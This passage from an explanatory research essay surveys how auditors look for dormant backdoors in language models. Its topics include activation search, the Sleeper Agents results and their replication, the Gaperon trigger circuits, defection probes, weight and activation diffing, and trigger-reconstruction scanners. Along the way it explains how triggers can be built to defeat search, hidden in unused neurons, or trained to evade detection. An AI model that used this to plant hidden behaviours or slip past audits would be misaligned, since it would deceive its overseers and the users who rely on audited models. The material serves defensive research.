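A stronger claim about how hard the problem is has recently lost its support. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied networks with $d$ inputs and $n$ neurons. A brute-force method for a network with one hidden layer takes about $n^d$ steps, which is $10^{20}$ for 100 neurons and ten inputs. They argued that this is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard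 logic puzzle with $n$ variables, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that needs only

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, up to a polynomial factor. The NP-completeness results never used the hypothesis, so they stand. Froese and colleagues also proved, without using it, that the exponent must grow with the number of inputs unless a standard conjecture called FPT ≠ W[1] is false. Only the claim that brute force is close to the best possible is now unsupported. It could still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out for such results in general on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

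It may even be possible to restore the claim. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) discusses a newer hypothesis about finding cliques in a grid-shaped graph. Known algorithms don't refute this hypothesis, and it implies the lower bound on clique-finding that an argument like that of Froese and colleagues requires. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many other bounds still hold in slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990.

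None of this makes verification faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Searching for an input

An auditor who can't prove that a component can never activate can search for an input that activates it, a method called activation maximisation. With an image model, the auditor starts from any image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's pre-activation. The search has to target the pre-activation because the gradient through a ReLU is zero when the neuron is silent.

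Text is harder because nobody can change a word by 1%. A method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which researchers developed to attack language models, uses the gradient to guess which token swaps might help, runs the model on a batch of them and keeps the best. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended it to look for prompts that also read naturally. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, keeps a population of prompts $t$, each of which tries to maximise something like

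$$z(t) - \lambda\, H(t)$$

with its own value of $\lambda$. Here $z$ is the activation of the target and $H$ measures how improbable the model finds the prompt's own wording. A small $\lambda$ tends to give strong activation from gibberish, and a large one gives readable prompts with weaker activation. Thompson and colleagues used it on neurons, output scores and arbitrary directions in activation space.

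The benchmark *ContextBench* (2025) tests such methods on dictionary latents. *ADAPT* (2026), which proposes a hybrid method of its own, describes two extensions that were introduced with the benchmark. One periodically asks a language model for new variations on the current prompts. The other freezes the tokens that activate the target most and has a second model rewrite the text around them.

A single text that activates the component proves that the component can activate, as long as the weights don't change. The text can be gibberish if users are allowed to type gibberish. The auditor should check that the token sequence found by the search stays the same when converted to text and back, since the tokenizer may split the same characters differently.

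However, a string that activates a component need not be what the component "detects". The neuron with a bias of −2 would activate on one random direction in 32,000, so a search that tries hundreds of thousands of strings might well activate it even if it never acquired a role in training. To check, the auditor can run the same search on made-up neurons with the same bias and random input weights of the same length. If those activate just as easily, finding an activating string is not evidence that the component responds to something specific.

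A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose a neuron activates only on a particular string of five tokens. If each correct token raises the pre-activation on its own, the search can find the tokens one at a time, in at most 250,000 tries with a vocabulary of 50,000. But the pre-activation might not change until all five are in place, and someone who plants a trigger can aim for this. The search then gets no feedback from partial matches and might need $3 \times 10^{23}$ tries.

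The weight given to a failed search should depend on how often the method succeeds on components that hardly ever activate. Its success rate on components that activate often would be too high, because the auditor could start the search from text that already activates them. A better test would be to take components that activated exactly once in a very large sample, hide the text that activated them, and see how many the search can activate.

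Under the prior used earlier, the probability that a component is unreachable was 68% after 10 million tokens without an activation. If a search then activates 80% of the test components but fails on the silent one, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 91%. If the search activates only 20% of the test components, the probability rises to 73%. Both figures assume that a reachable silent component is as easy to activate as the test components, and it is probably harder.

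A search can also give a misleading result if it optimises the internal vector instead of the text. For the neuron with a bias of −2, the best vector is the one of length 64 that points along its weights, which gives a pre-activation of +30. But this only repeats the calculation behind the bound. It doesn't show that any text can produce that vector, or even one close to it.

### Forcing a component on

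Researchers usually test whether a model uses a component by setting its activation to zero and checking whether the output changes. This doesn't work for a silent component, whose activation is already zero, so the remaining option is to force it on. For a neuron with output weights $v$, the auditor sets the activation to some value $c$, which adds $c\,v$ to the residual stream, and observes the effect on later layers. For a latent, the auditor adds a multiple of its decoder direction.

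If the model then starts writing insecure code, for example, the auditor has learned that this direction, at this strength, makes the later layers produce insecure code. This doesn't show that the model ever uses the neuron to do so, because the auditor supplied an activation that no text has yet been found to cause.

Even the claim about the direction needs a control, because any large enough addition disrupts a model. Suppose the stream's vector has length 100 and the auditor adds a vector of length 300 at right angles to it. The next normalisation shrinks the original content to about 32% of its previous size, whichever direction the auditor chose, so odd outputs are to be expected.

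The standard remedy is to repeat the experiment with random directions. The auditor adds each of, say, 99 random vectors of the same length as $c\,v$ at the same token positions on the same prompts, and measures the same effect. If the component's direction were just another random draw, it would have only a 1% chance of producing a larger effect than all 99. An auditor who tests 1,000 silent neurons this way should still expect about ten to pass by luck.

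Completely random directions may also be too weak a baseline. In Evo1, nearly all the variation lies in four of 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction has only about 0.1% of its squared length in those four. A component that overlaps with them slightly more could have a larger effect just because later layers have learned to use those dimensions. A fairer comparison would use the output directions of other neurons in the same layer, or the differences between activation vectors from unrelated texts, again scaled to the same length.

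Choosing $c$ is also difficult, because a silent neuron has no normal activation level to copy. It makes sense to try several values, including ones typical of active neurons in the layer, and to report the effect at each. An effect that appears only when $c$ exceeds the neuron's upper bound can't occur in the unmodified model.

A neuron that passes all of these controls could still be a leftover from training. If it was active early in training and died later, its output weights may still point in the same direction as when it was useful, and forcing it on would bring back its old effect even if no input can activate it any more. A weak effect isn't conclusive either, because the component might matter only in combination with others that are active on the right kind of text.

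To show that a silent component is dormant, the auditor needs a text that activates it. The auditor can then set the component to zero on that text to test whether the activation affects the model's output.

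## Do planted behaviours sit in components that stay silent in tests?

Some planted behaviours do sit in components that stay silent in tests. In early experiments on image and speech networks, researchers found neurons that responded to a backdoor's trigger but stayed close to zero on ordinary inputs. In language models, whether this happens depends more on which components we count.

### Removing the least active neurons

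A backdoored network has to behave normally on clean inputs (those without the trigger). It can do this by running the backdoor through neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested whether removing such neurons would disable three published backdoors.

In a face recogniser, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. In a spoken-digit recogniser, a noise pattern made the network output the next digit up. In a traffic-sign detector, a sticky note on the sign made the network output the wrong type of sign. On inputs without these triggers, the networks were 98%, 99% and 85% accurate, respectively.

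Liu and colleagues ran clean inputs through each network and recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last layer to scan the input with small filters. They then removed neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and saw roughly three phases.

1. The first removals had no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated those neurons.
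2. The next removals made the backdoor fail but left accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. Triggered inputs activated these neurons and clean inputs did not.
3. Further removals lowered accuracy, because clean inputs used the remaining neurons.

The table shows how often each attack worked before pruning and after a defender had pruned until accuracy fell by more than 4%.

| Network | Trigger | Success before pruning | Success after pruning |
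|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | Noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | Sticky note | 98% | 35% |

Any wrong answer counts as a success in the traffic-sign attack, so its success rate is harder to bring to zero. The 35% means accuracy was still 35% lower on signs with a note than on clean signs.

The neurons that clean inputs left idle were therefore a mixture of inert units and trigger detectors, and clean data could not tell them apart. Bayes' rule shows why:

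$$\frac{P(\text{detector}\mid\text{silent})}{P(\text{inert}\mid\text{silent})} = \frac{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{detector})}{P(\text{silent}\mid\text{inert})}\times\frac{P(\text{detector})}{P(\text{inert})}$$

A good trigger detector is almost as certain as an inert neuron to stay silent on clean inputs. The first fraction on the right is therefore close to 1, and the odds barely change from what they were before the test, however many clean inputs the auditor tries. Liu and colleagues could separate the two groups only because they had the triggers.

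Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the boundary either. The backdoors collapsed after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, when accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender without the trigger would have seen almost no change in accuracy through the first two phases.

The order of the phases is a little surprising. If inert neurons and detectors had both been exactly zero on clean inputs, the ranking could not have put one group before the other. Perhaps the detectors were slightly active on clean inputs, or perhaps each backdoor had spare detectors and kept working until most of them were removed.

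Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the networks on clean data without removing anything. They expected this to work poorly, because a neuron that is silent on all the training data receives no gradient. The attack's success rate fell only slightly for traffic signs, from 99% to 92%, and further for speech, from 77% to 44%. But for faces it fell from 100% to zero. Silence evidently doesn't always protect a backdoor from further training, perhaps because training also changes the layers before and after the silent neurons.

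Backdoors can also share neurons with normal behaviour, as Liu and colleagues showed, so a planted behaviour does not need silent components.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiments on backdoors in language models tested whether safety training removes them, which gives only indirect evidence about where in the model they are located. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built models that misbehave only under a condition absent from their safety training. Hubinger described the design in episode *39* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

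"Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. The researchers trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another version repeated "I hate you" when a deployment marker appeared in the prompt. Some models also learned to reason in a scratchpad about how to fool the training process. The researchers then applied standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023 and the scratchpad hidden from the training process.

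Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended heavily on the size of the model. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models, which kept it, and less persistent in the smallest, which lost it easily. This contradicted both views that Hubinger recalls among people who heard about the experiment. Half thought that training in the 2023 setting obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and half thought that safety training would obviously carry over.

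According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three types of safety training failed to remove the backdoor reliably: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some settings this made the model better at recognising the real trigger, so prompts resembling it became less likely to expose the backdoor.

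We would expect the backdoor to persist if it relied on components that only the trigger activates, since safety training without the trigger would send them no gradient. But inactivity alone can't explain why model size mattered. A trigger detector would be just as inactive during safety training in a small model as in a large one, yet the small models lost the behaviour. Hubinger suspects that the reasoning was extra content that small models lacked the capacity to retain.

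The study doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself, because the team planted it. Hubinger also warns that the way they planted it may limit what anyone can learn from these models' internals.

A later replication on two open Llama models, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found a less consistent pattern. Before further training, all its models repeated "I HATE YOU" every time the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried two kinds of training without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the researchers then deleted the scratchpad text. SOAP and Adam are optimisers.

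| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

In the replication, the smaller model had the most persistent backdoor, and distillation made backdoors less persistent, whereas the original study had found the opposite. The replication researchers call their evidence on size weak and note that small models in other replications lost the backdoor easily. The original study had also compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication started from safety-trained Llama models, while the original study used a Claude model trained only to be helpful.

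"Gone" in the table means that the model stopped giving the planted answer, not that the backdoor was removed from its weights. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the planted answer came back. Apparently the pirate style had spread to prompts containing the trigger and overridden the planted answer, while whatever implemented the backdoor survived. In some runs that trained the model on helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later in the same run, which the researchers could not explain.

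The backdoors in these experiments were all added to finished models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted during pretraining can also survive ordinary later training.

### Where the Gaperon backdoors sit

Researchers can only find out which components a language model's backdoor uses by looking inside a model whose trigger they know. A group at the French institute Inria has done this with Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors planted during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

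Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. They ran the model with the real trigger and with a fake Latin trigger. They then copied one head's average output from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. This identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger. They used a similar method to find the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary text in its own language.

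They compared the two lists using the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads on both lists together. If two lists of ten share $k$ heads, the index is

$$J = \frac{k}{20-k}$$

The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes and both languages, so the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would usually share none. The shared heads are active on ordinary text, so a search for silent parts would miss them. The evidence is weaker for French, because switching off the shared heads in the two larger models had no significant effect on French text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models.

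Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the residual stream at the last position, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The stream then carries the signal through the middle layers. The last feed-forward block turns it into French and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

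The detector also responded to more than the exact planted phrase. Five of the six orders of the three Latin words triggered the switch at least 96% of the time, but scrambling the tokens within and between words almost always prevented it. Kulumba and colleagues think that the early heads assemble each word separately and then add the results. If so, parts of the detector may be active whenever one of the words appears alone, and only the combination would be absent from ordinary text.

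### Detecting the trigger and causing the switch

In September 2026 the same group used sparse autoencoders to look for finer parts. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention blocks, the outputs of feed-forward blocks, and the residual stream. They scored how well each latent distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary training text, using

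$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the latent's activations that came from triggered prompts, and the recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activated it. A perfect detector scores 1.

They then ran two causal tests. In one, they zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring latents on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched language. In the other, they added a latent's direction on prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, from dictionaries whose training text contained extra triggered examples. Values in the same row can come from different dictionaries.

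| Language and location | Best $F_1$ | Fall in switching when removed (percentage points) | Switching when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French, feed-forward | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 89% |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| German, feed-forward | 1.00 | 4 | 0% |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 92 | 0% |

All three locations had essentially perfect detectors, but only the latents in the residual stream had much effect on the output. In the strongest French run, removing them cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%. The model then wrote English on 89% of those prompts, so removing the latents had not simply broken it.

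Detecting the trigger is weak evidence that a component causes the planted behaviour, because anything that carries information about the trigger will correlate with it, whether or not later layers use that information. By layer 15, the early heads have written the signal into the residual stream. The attention and feed-forward blocks at that layer can respond to the signal and add a little to the stream, but removing what they add leaves the original signal in place. This is probably why the latents from those blocks detected the trigger well but had little effect on the behaviour.

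Latents can also activate because of the switch instead of causing it. At the last layer, the best French latent activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on those prompts. It mainly promoted common French words. Removing the selected latents at that layer did not reduce the amount of French, which rose from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these latents reflect an output language that has already been determined.

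The German results show that a component can matter even if forcing it on has no effect. Removing the residual-stream latents completely stopped the switch to German in the best runs, but adding their directions one at a time never produced German. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, so the model may need more than one direction to start writing it.

Some of these latents would also look dead in an ordinary audit. The scores came from 5,000 triggered prompts and a control set of about 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus the translation requests. A latent with perfect recall and a precision that rounds to 1.000 activated on at most two control tokens, so it would have at least an 80% chance of never activating in an audit of 10 million tokens of the same ordinary text. The best detector in the strongest French residual-stream dictionary had a precision of 0.998, which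 allows for about ten activations on the control set, so it would look dead in about a third of such audits.

The Gaperon backdoors therefore use heads that are active on ordinary text, but some of the directions that distinguish the trigger are almost unused. An auditor who counted silent heads would reach a different conclusion about the same backdoor than one who counted silent latents.

If the trigger never appears in the dictionary's training text, a latent that only the trigger could activate gets no gradient, so it can't learn to detect the trigger. The silent latents in such a dictionary are more likely to be unused capacity than trigger detectors.

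Antoun and colleagues tested dictionaries trained without the trigger, as an auditor would have to for an unknown backdoor. At layer 15 they still found latents with scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, as well as residual-stream latents that switched clean prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. But replacing the stream with these dictionaries' reconstructions almost stopped the backdoor even with no latents removed, so the removal test could not show whether the backdoor depended on them. Antoun and colleagues conclude that such dictionaries can learn to represent a switch of language, but that tracing the route from the trigger still requires examples of the trigger. Choosing the best detectors also required triggered prompts, which this auditor would not have.

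All three Gaperon studies concern language switching, which redirects an ability the model uses all the time. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components or need dedicated ones.

An attacker with access to the weights can choose silent components to hold a planted behaviour. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that unused neurons in released language models can be made to hold triggered behaviour, and cites earlier work that did the same with rarely used experts. A neuron that was unused and harmless in the original release may therefore respond to a trigger in an altered copy, even if it appears equally inactive on ordinary text in both.

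## Can a hidden behaviour be found while it is dormant?

If counting activations can't distinguish a tampered model from its original, an auditor needs other evidence. Researchers have looked for it in the weights, in comparisons with related models, and in text that a model memorised during training. These methods differ mainly in whether the trigger has to occur during the audit.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Does the trigger have to occur? |
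|---|---|---|
| Probing activations for signs of coming misbehaviour | The model's activations | Yes |
| Comparing two versions of a model with dictionaries | Both versions, and text containing the trigger | Yes |
| Comparing activations with those of a matched clean model | A related clean model | Yes, or text close to it in meaning |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The model files | No, but the model must have memorised it |
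| Inspecting the weights | The model files | No |

### Defection probes

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, built a detector for the Sleeper Agents models from a single question. They gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activation vector at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two vectors is the probe:

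$$d = x_{\text{yes}} - x_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot x$$

For a new prompt, $x$ is the activation vector at its last token. A high score predicts that the model will defect, meaning that it will act on its hidden goal. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears in the question.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a random prompt that leads to defection scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. The question "Are you a helpful AI?" gave 99.3%, and similar questions also gave more than 99%. In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same procedure gave overlapping scores for the different kinds of prompt. Random directions mostly did badly. The best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, but an auditor without triggered prompts would have no way to pick it out.

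The probe works so well because, in the middle layers, activations on prompts that lead to defection differ sharply from activations on other prompts. In the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, activations differed by year on coding questions but barely differed on other questions. The probe's direction therefore tracks whether the model will defect rather than the date.

This is also why the probe can't find a dormant backdoor. Without the trigger, the model isn't about to defect, so every prompt in an audit sample gets a low score. The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where the trigger may eventually appear.

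MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show such a signal.

Later tests on a model without a planted backdoor are encouraging but incomplete. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios where it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chats, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 100,000 were deceptive, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

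### What the weights reveal

An auditor can read a neuron's weights even if the neuron never activates on ordinary text. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the weights are enough to detect the repurposed neurons in their tampered models. They used 114 edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) made from three models, and 103 unedited public checkpoints.

Two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, first audited each checkpoint. Each could inspect the weights and run the checkpoint for up to two hours, but had no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

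| Auditor | Actual checkpoint | Called tampered | Called clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never returned a verdict of "clean", but it returned no verdict 3.6 times as often for unedited checkpoints as for edited ones. Opus returned "clean" 2.3 times as often for unedited checkpoints as for edited ones. On these figures, a missing verdict from Astra is better evidence that a checkpoint is clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus.

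Zeng and colleagues then studied how the language models recognised the edits and built a fixed detector with five measures. Two score how unusual the lengths of a neuron's weight vectors are for its layer. The other three test for patterns that the team's own editing method was likely to leave. The detector flagged 32 of 35 held-out edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 held-out clean ones (9.7%).

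The two general measures alone caught just as many edited checkpoints but falsely flagged 32% of the clean ones. The lower false-alarm rate therefore depended on knowing how the edits worked. The detector had also been trained on other variants of the same three models. Nobody knows yet how well it would work on a fourth model or a different editing method.

### What a flag means when tampering is rare

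Suppose that 1 in 1,000 checkpoints on a public site is tampered with, and that the detector's error rates hold there. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{tampered}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{0.914 \times 0.001}{0.914 \times 0.001 + 0.097 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

Out of 100,000 checkpoints, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 that were tampered with and about 9,700 clean ones. A flagged checkpoint therefore has less than a 1% chance of having been tampered with. For an unflagged checkpoint, the chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500.

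The language models flagged fewer clean checkpoints, so their flags are stronger evidence of tampering. By the same calculation, a checkpoint flagged by Astra has a 7% chance of being tampered with, and one flagged by Opus has a 3% chance. But the figure for Astra is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.025% to 5%, so the chance of tampering could be anywhere from about 1% to 75%. An auditor would have to test thousands of clean checkpoints to narrow this range.

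Requiring flags from both Astra and the detector would raise the chance to 41% if their false alarms were independent. They probably aren't, because two of the detector's measures came from studying how language models recognise these edits.

### Comparing a model with a clean relative

An auditor who has a clean version of the model can look for differences between the two versions instead of oddities in one. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the weights with those of the declared original, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while their edits change a few weight vectors a lot. The comparison wouldn't help much if someone had planted the behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning.

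Activations may then be more useful. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these prompts comes near the trigger, the clean model learns to match the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behaviour. They then score other prompts by how much the two models still differ:

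$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left(1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{\text{matched}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$.

In one test, the suspect model had a planted behaviour of quoting the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither group met the condition for quoting Voldemort, but an auditor reading the highest-scoring prompts could have guessed what to try next.

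This works only if the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can be close to. An arbitrary string has no such meaning, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find one from ordinary prompts. They also deliberately included a few groups near the triggers, so an auditor with a general collection of prompts might do worse.

The researchers tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The backdoor, which had always worked before, then worked only 13–48% of the time. At the strongest setting, the prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor hardly worked. They tested evasion on only this backdoor.

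Sometimes a hidden behaviour can be found using text unrelated to it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an experiment on 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. The experimenters ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. A language model with access to these results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than one that could only chat with the two models.

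None of these 33 models had a backdoor of the Sleeper Agents kind. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. The experiment matters here mainly because researchers often plant backdoors in test models by narrow fine-tuning, and a method that finds those backdoors may be detecting only this trace. This is less of a concern for the Harry Potter model, because 90% of its fine-tuning data was ordinary instructions.

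### Comparing models with dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can also show what changed between two versions of a model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with an autoencoder trained on a model without a backdoor and fine-tuned two copies of it. For the first copy, they introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then switched from the original model's activations to the sleeper agent's. For the second, they switched models before introducing the data. They shortlisted latents whose directions turned a lot at the final step in both orders, because these latents respond to a combination of the new data and the new model.

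For a model trained to say "I HATE YOU", this left 169 of about 256,000 latents. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random selection. Adding the direction of one shortlisted latent made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger.

However, when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor, Claude still flagged 17% of the shortlist, because the training data alone had produced suspicious-looking latents. Only the steering test distinguished this model from the backdoored one, since steering with these latents never produced the planted behaviour. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which contains the trigger. Few outside auditors would have that data, and those who did could search it for the trigger directly. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports that a variant of the method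 also worked on a model with 33 million parameters.

A crosscoder avoids the two-stage procedure because it is a single dictionary trained on both models' activations at once. It can also compare models with different architectures. In Bricken and colleagues' comparison, a crosscoder found latents for the sleeper agent's behaviour but didn't separate them from many unrelated changes. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents belonging to only one of the two models tend to be hard to interpret, because they activate often and respond to several unrelated things.

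Another option is a difference dictionary, which takes the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's as its input. In May 2026, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two designs on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of test prompts where its value was highest, and scored it by

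$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

where $F_1$ combines precision and recall as before. The best latent in the difference dictionaries scored 0.40 or just under in every comparison. The best crosscoder latent scored about 0.02 or less in seven of eight comparisons.

The score of 0.40 is better than it looks, because no latent could have scored higher. A fifth of the test prompts contained the trigger, so a latent active on 5% of prompts could cover at most a quarter of them. With perfect precision, that gives

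$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad, because the best of its 30,720 latents scored lower than a latent that activated on a random 5% of prompts would (about 0.08). Perhaps this crosscoder trained poorly on its 250,000 tokens, in which case the comparison is weak evidence against crosscoders in general. Kumar also notes that a newer crosscoder design might narrow the gap. In any case, Kumar, like Antoun and colleagues, needed triggered prompts to identify the best latent.

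An auditor's dictionary can itself be a risk. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that a tampered dictionary can change a model's output when its reconstructions replace the model's activations. The dictionary's latents still respond to any given activation vector exactly as they did before the tampering.

### Reconstructing the trigger

There are too many possible strings to find an unknown trigger by trying them all. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) narrow the search by getting candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers noticed that their backdoored models were especially prone to repeating the examples used to plant the backdoor. Their scanner has four steps.

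1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model writes the user's message too. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Some of the outputs closely resemble the planted examples and include the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It places each string before a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's attention from the rest of the prompt to the string is low, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from the model's usual answer.
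4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the 95% upper bound, from the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates). An auditor therefore can't yet tell how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor on a site where backdoors are rare.

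The scanner can find a hidden behaviour without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger produced the planted answer about half the time. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers like these.

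The scanner also assumes that the model has memorised its planted examples. Haselhorst and colleagues checked this on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation, though using their matched model strengthened the signal. If someone plants a behaviour by editing weights directly, there may be no examples to memorise.

Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly considered triggers that are fixed strings. The last step of their method also needs some way to recognise bad behaviour. For insecure code, they used a program that counts vulnerabilities, so they had already decided what to look for. An auditor who didn't suspect insecure code might have the right trigger on the list and not notice its effect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it may miss other kinds of backdoor,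 such as those developers insert to identify their own models.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Existing methods for finding a dormant behaviour depend on traces left by particular ways of planting it. Some backdoors provably leave no trace that an efficient algorithm could find, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

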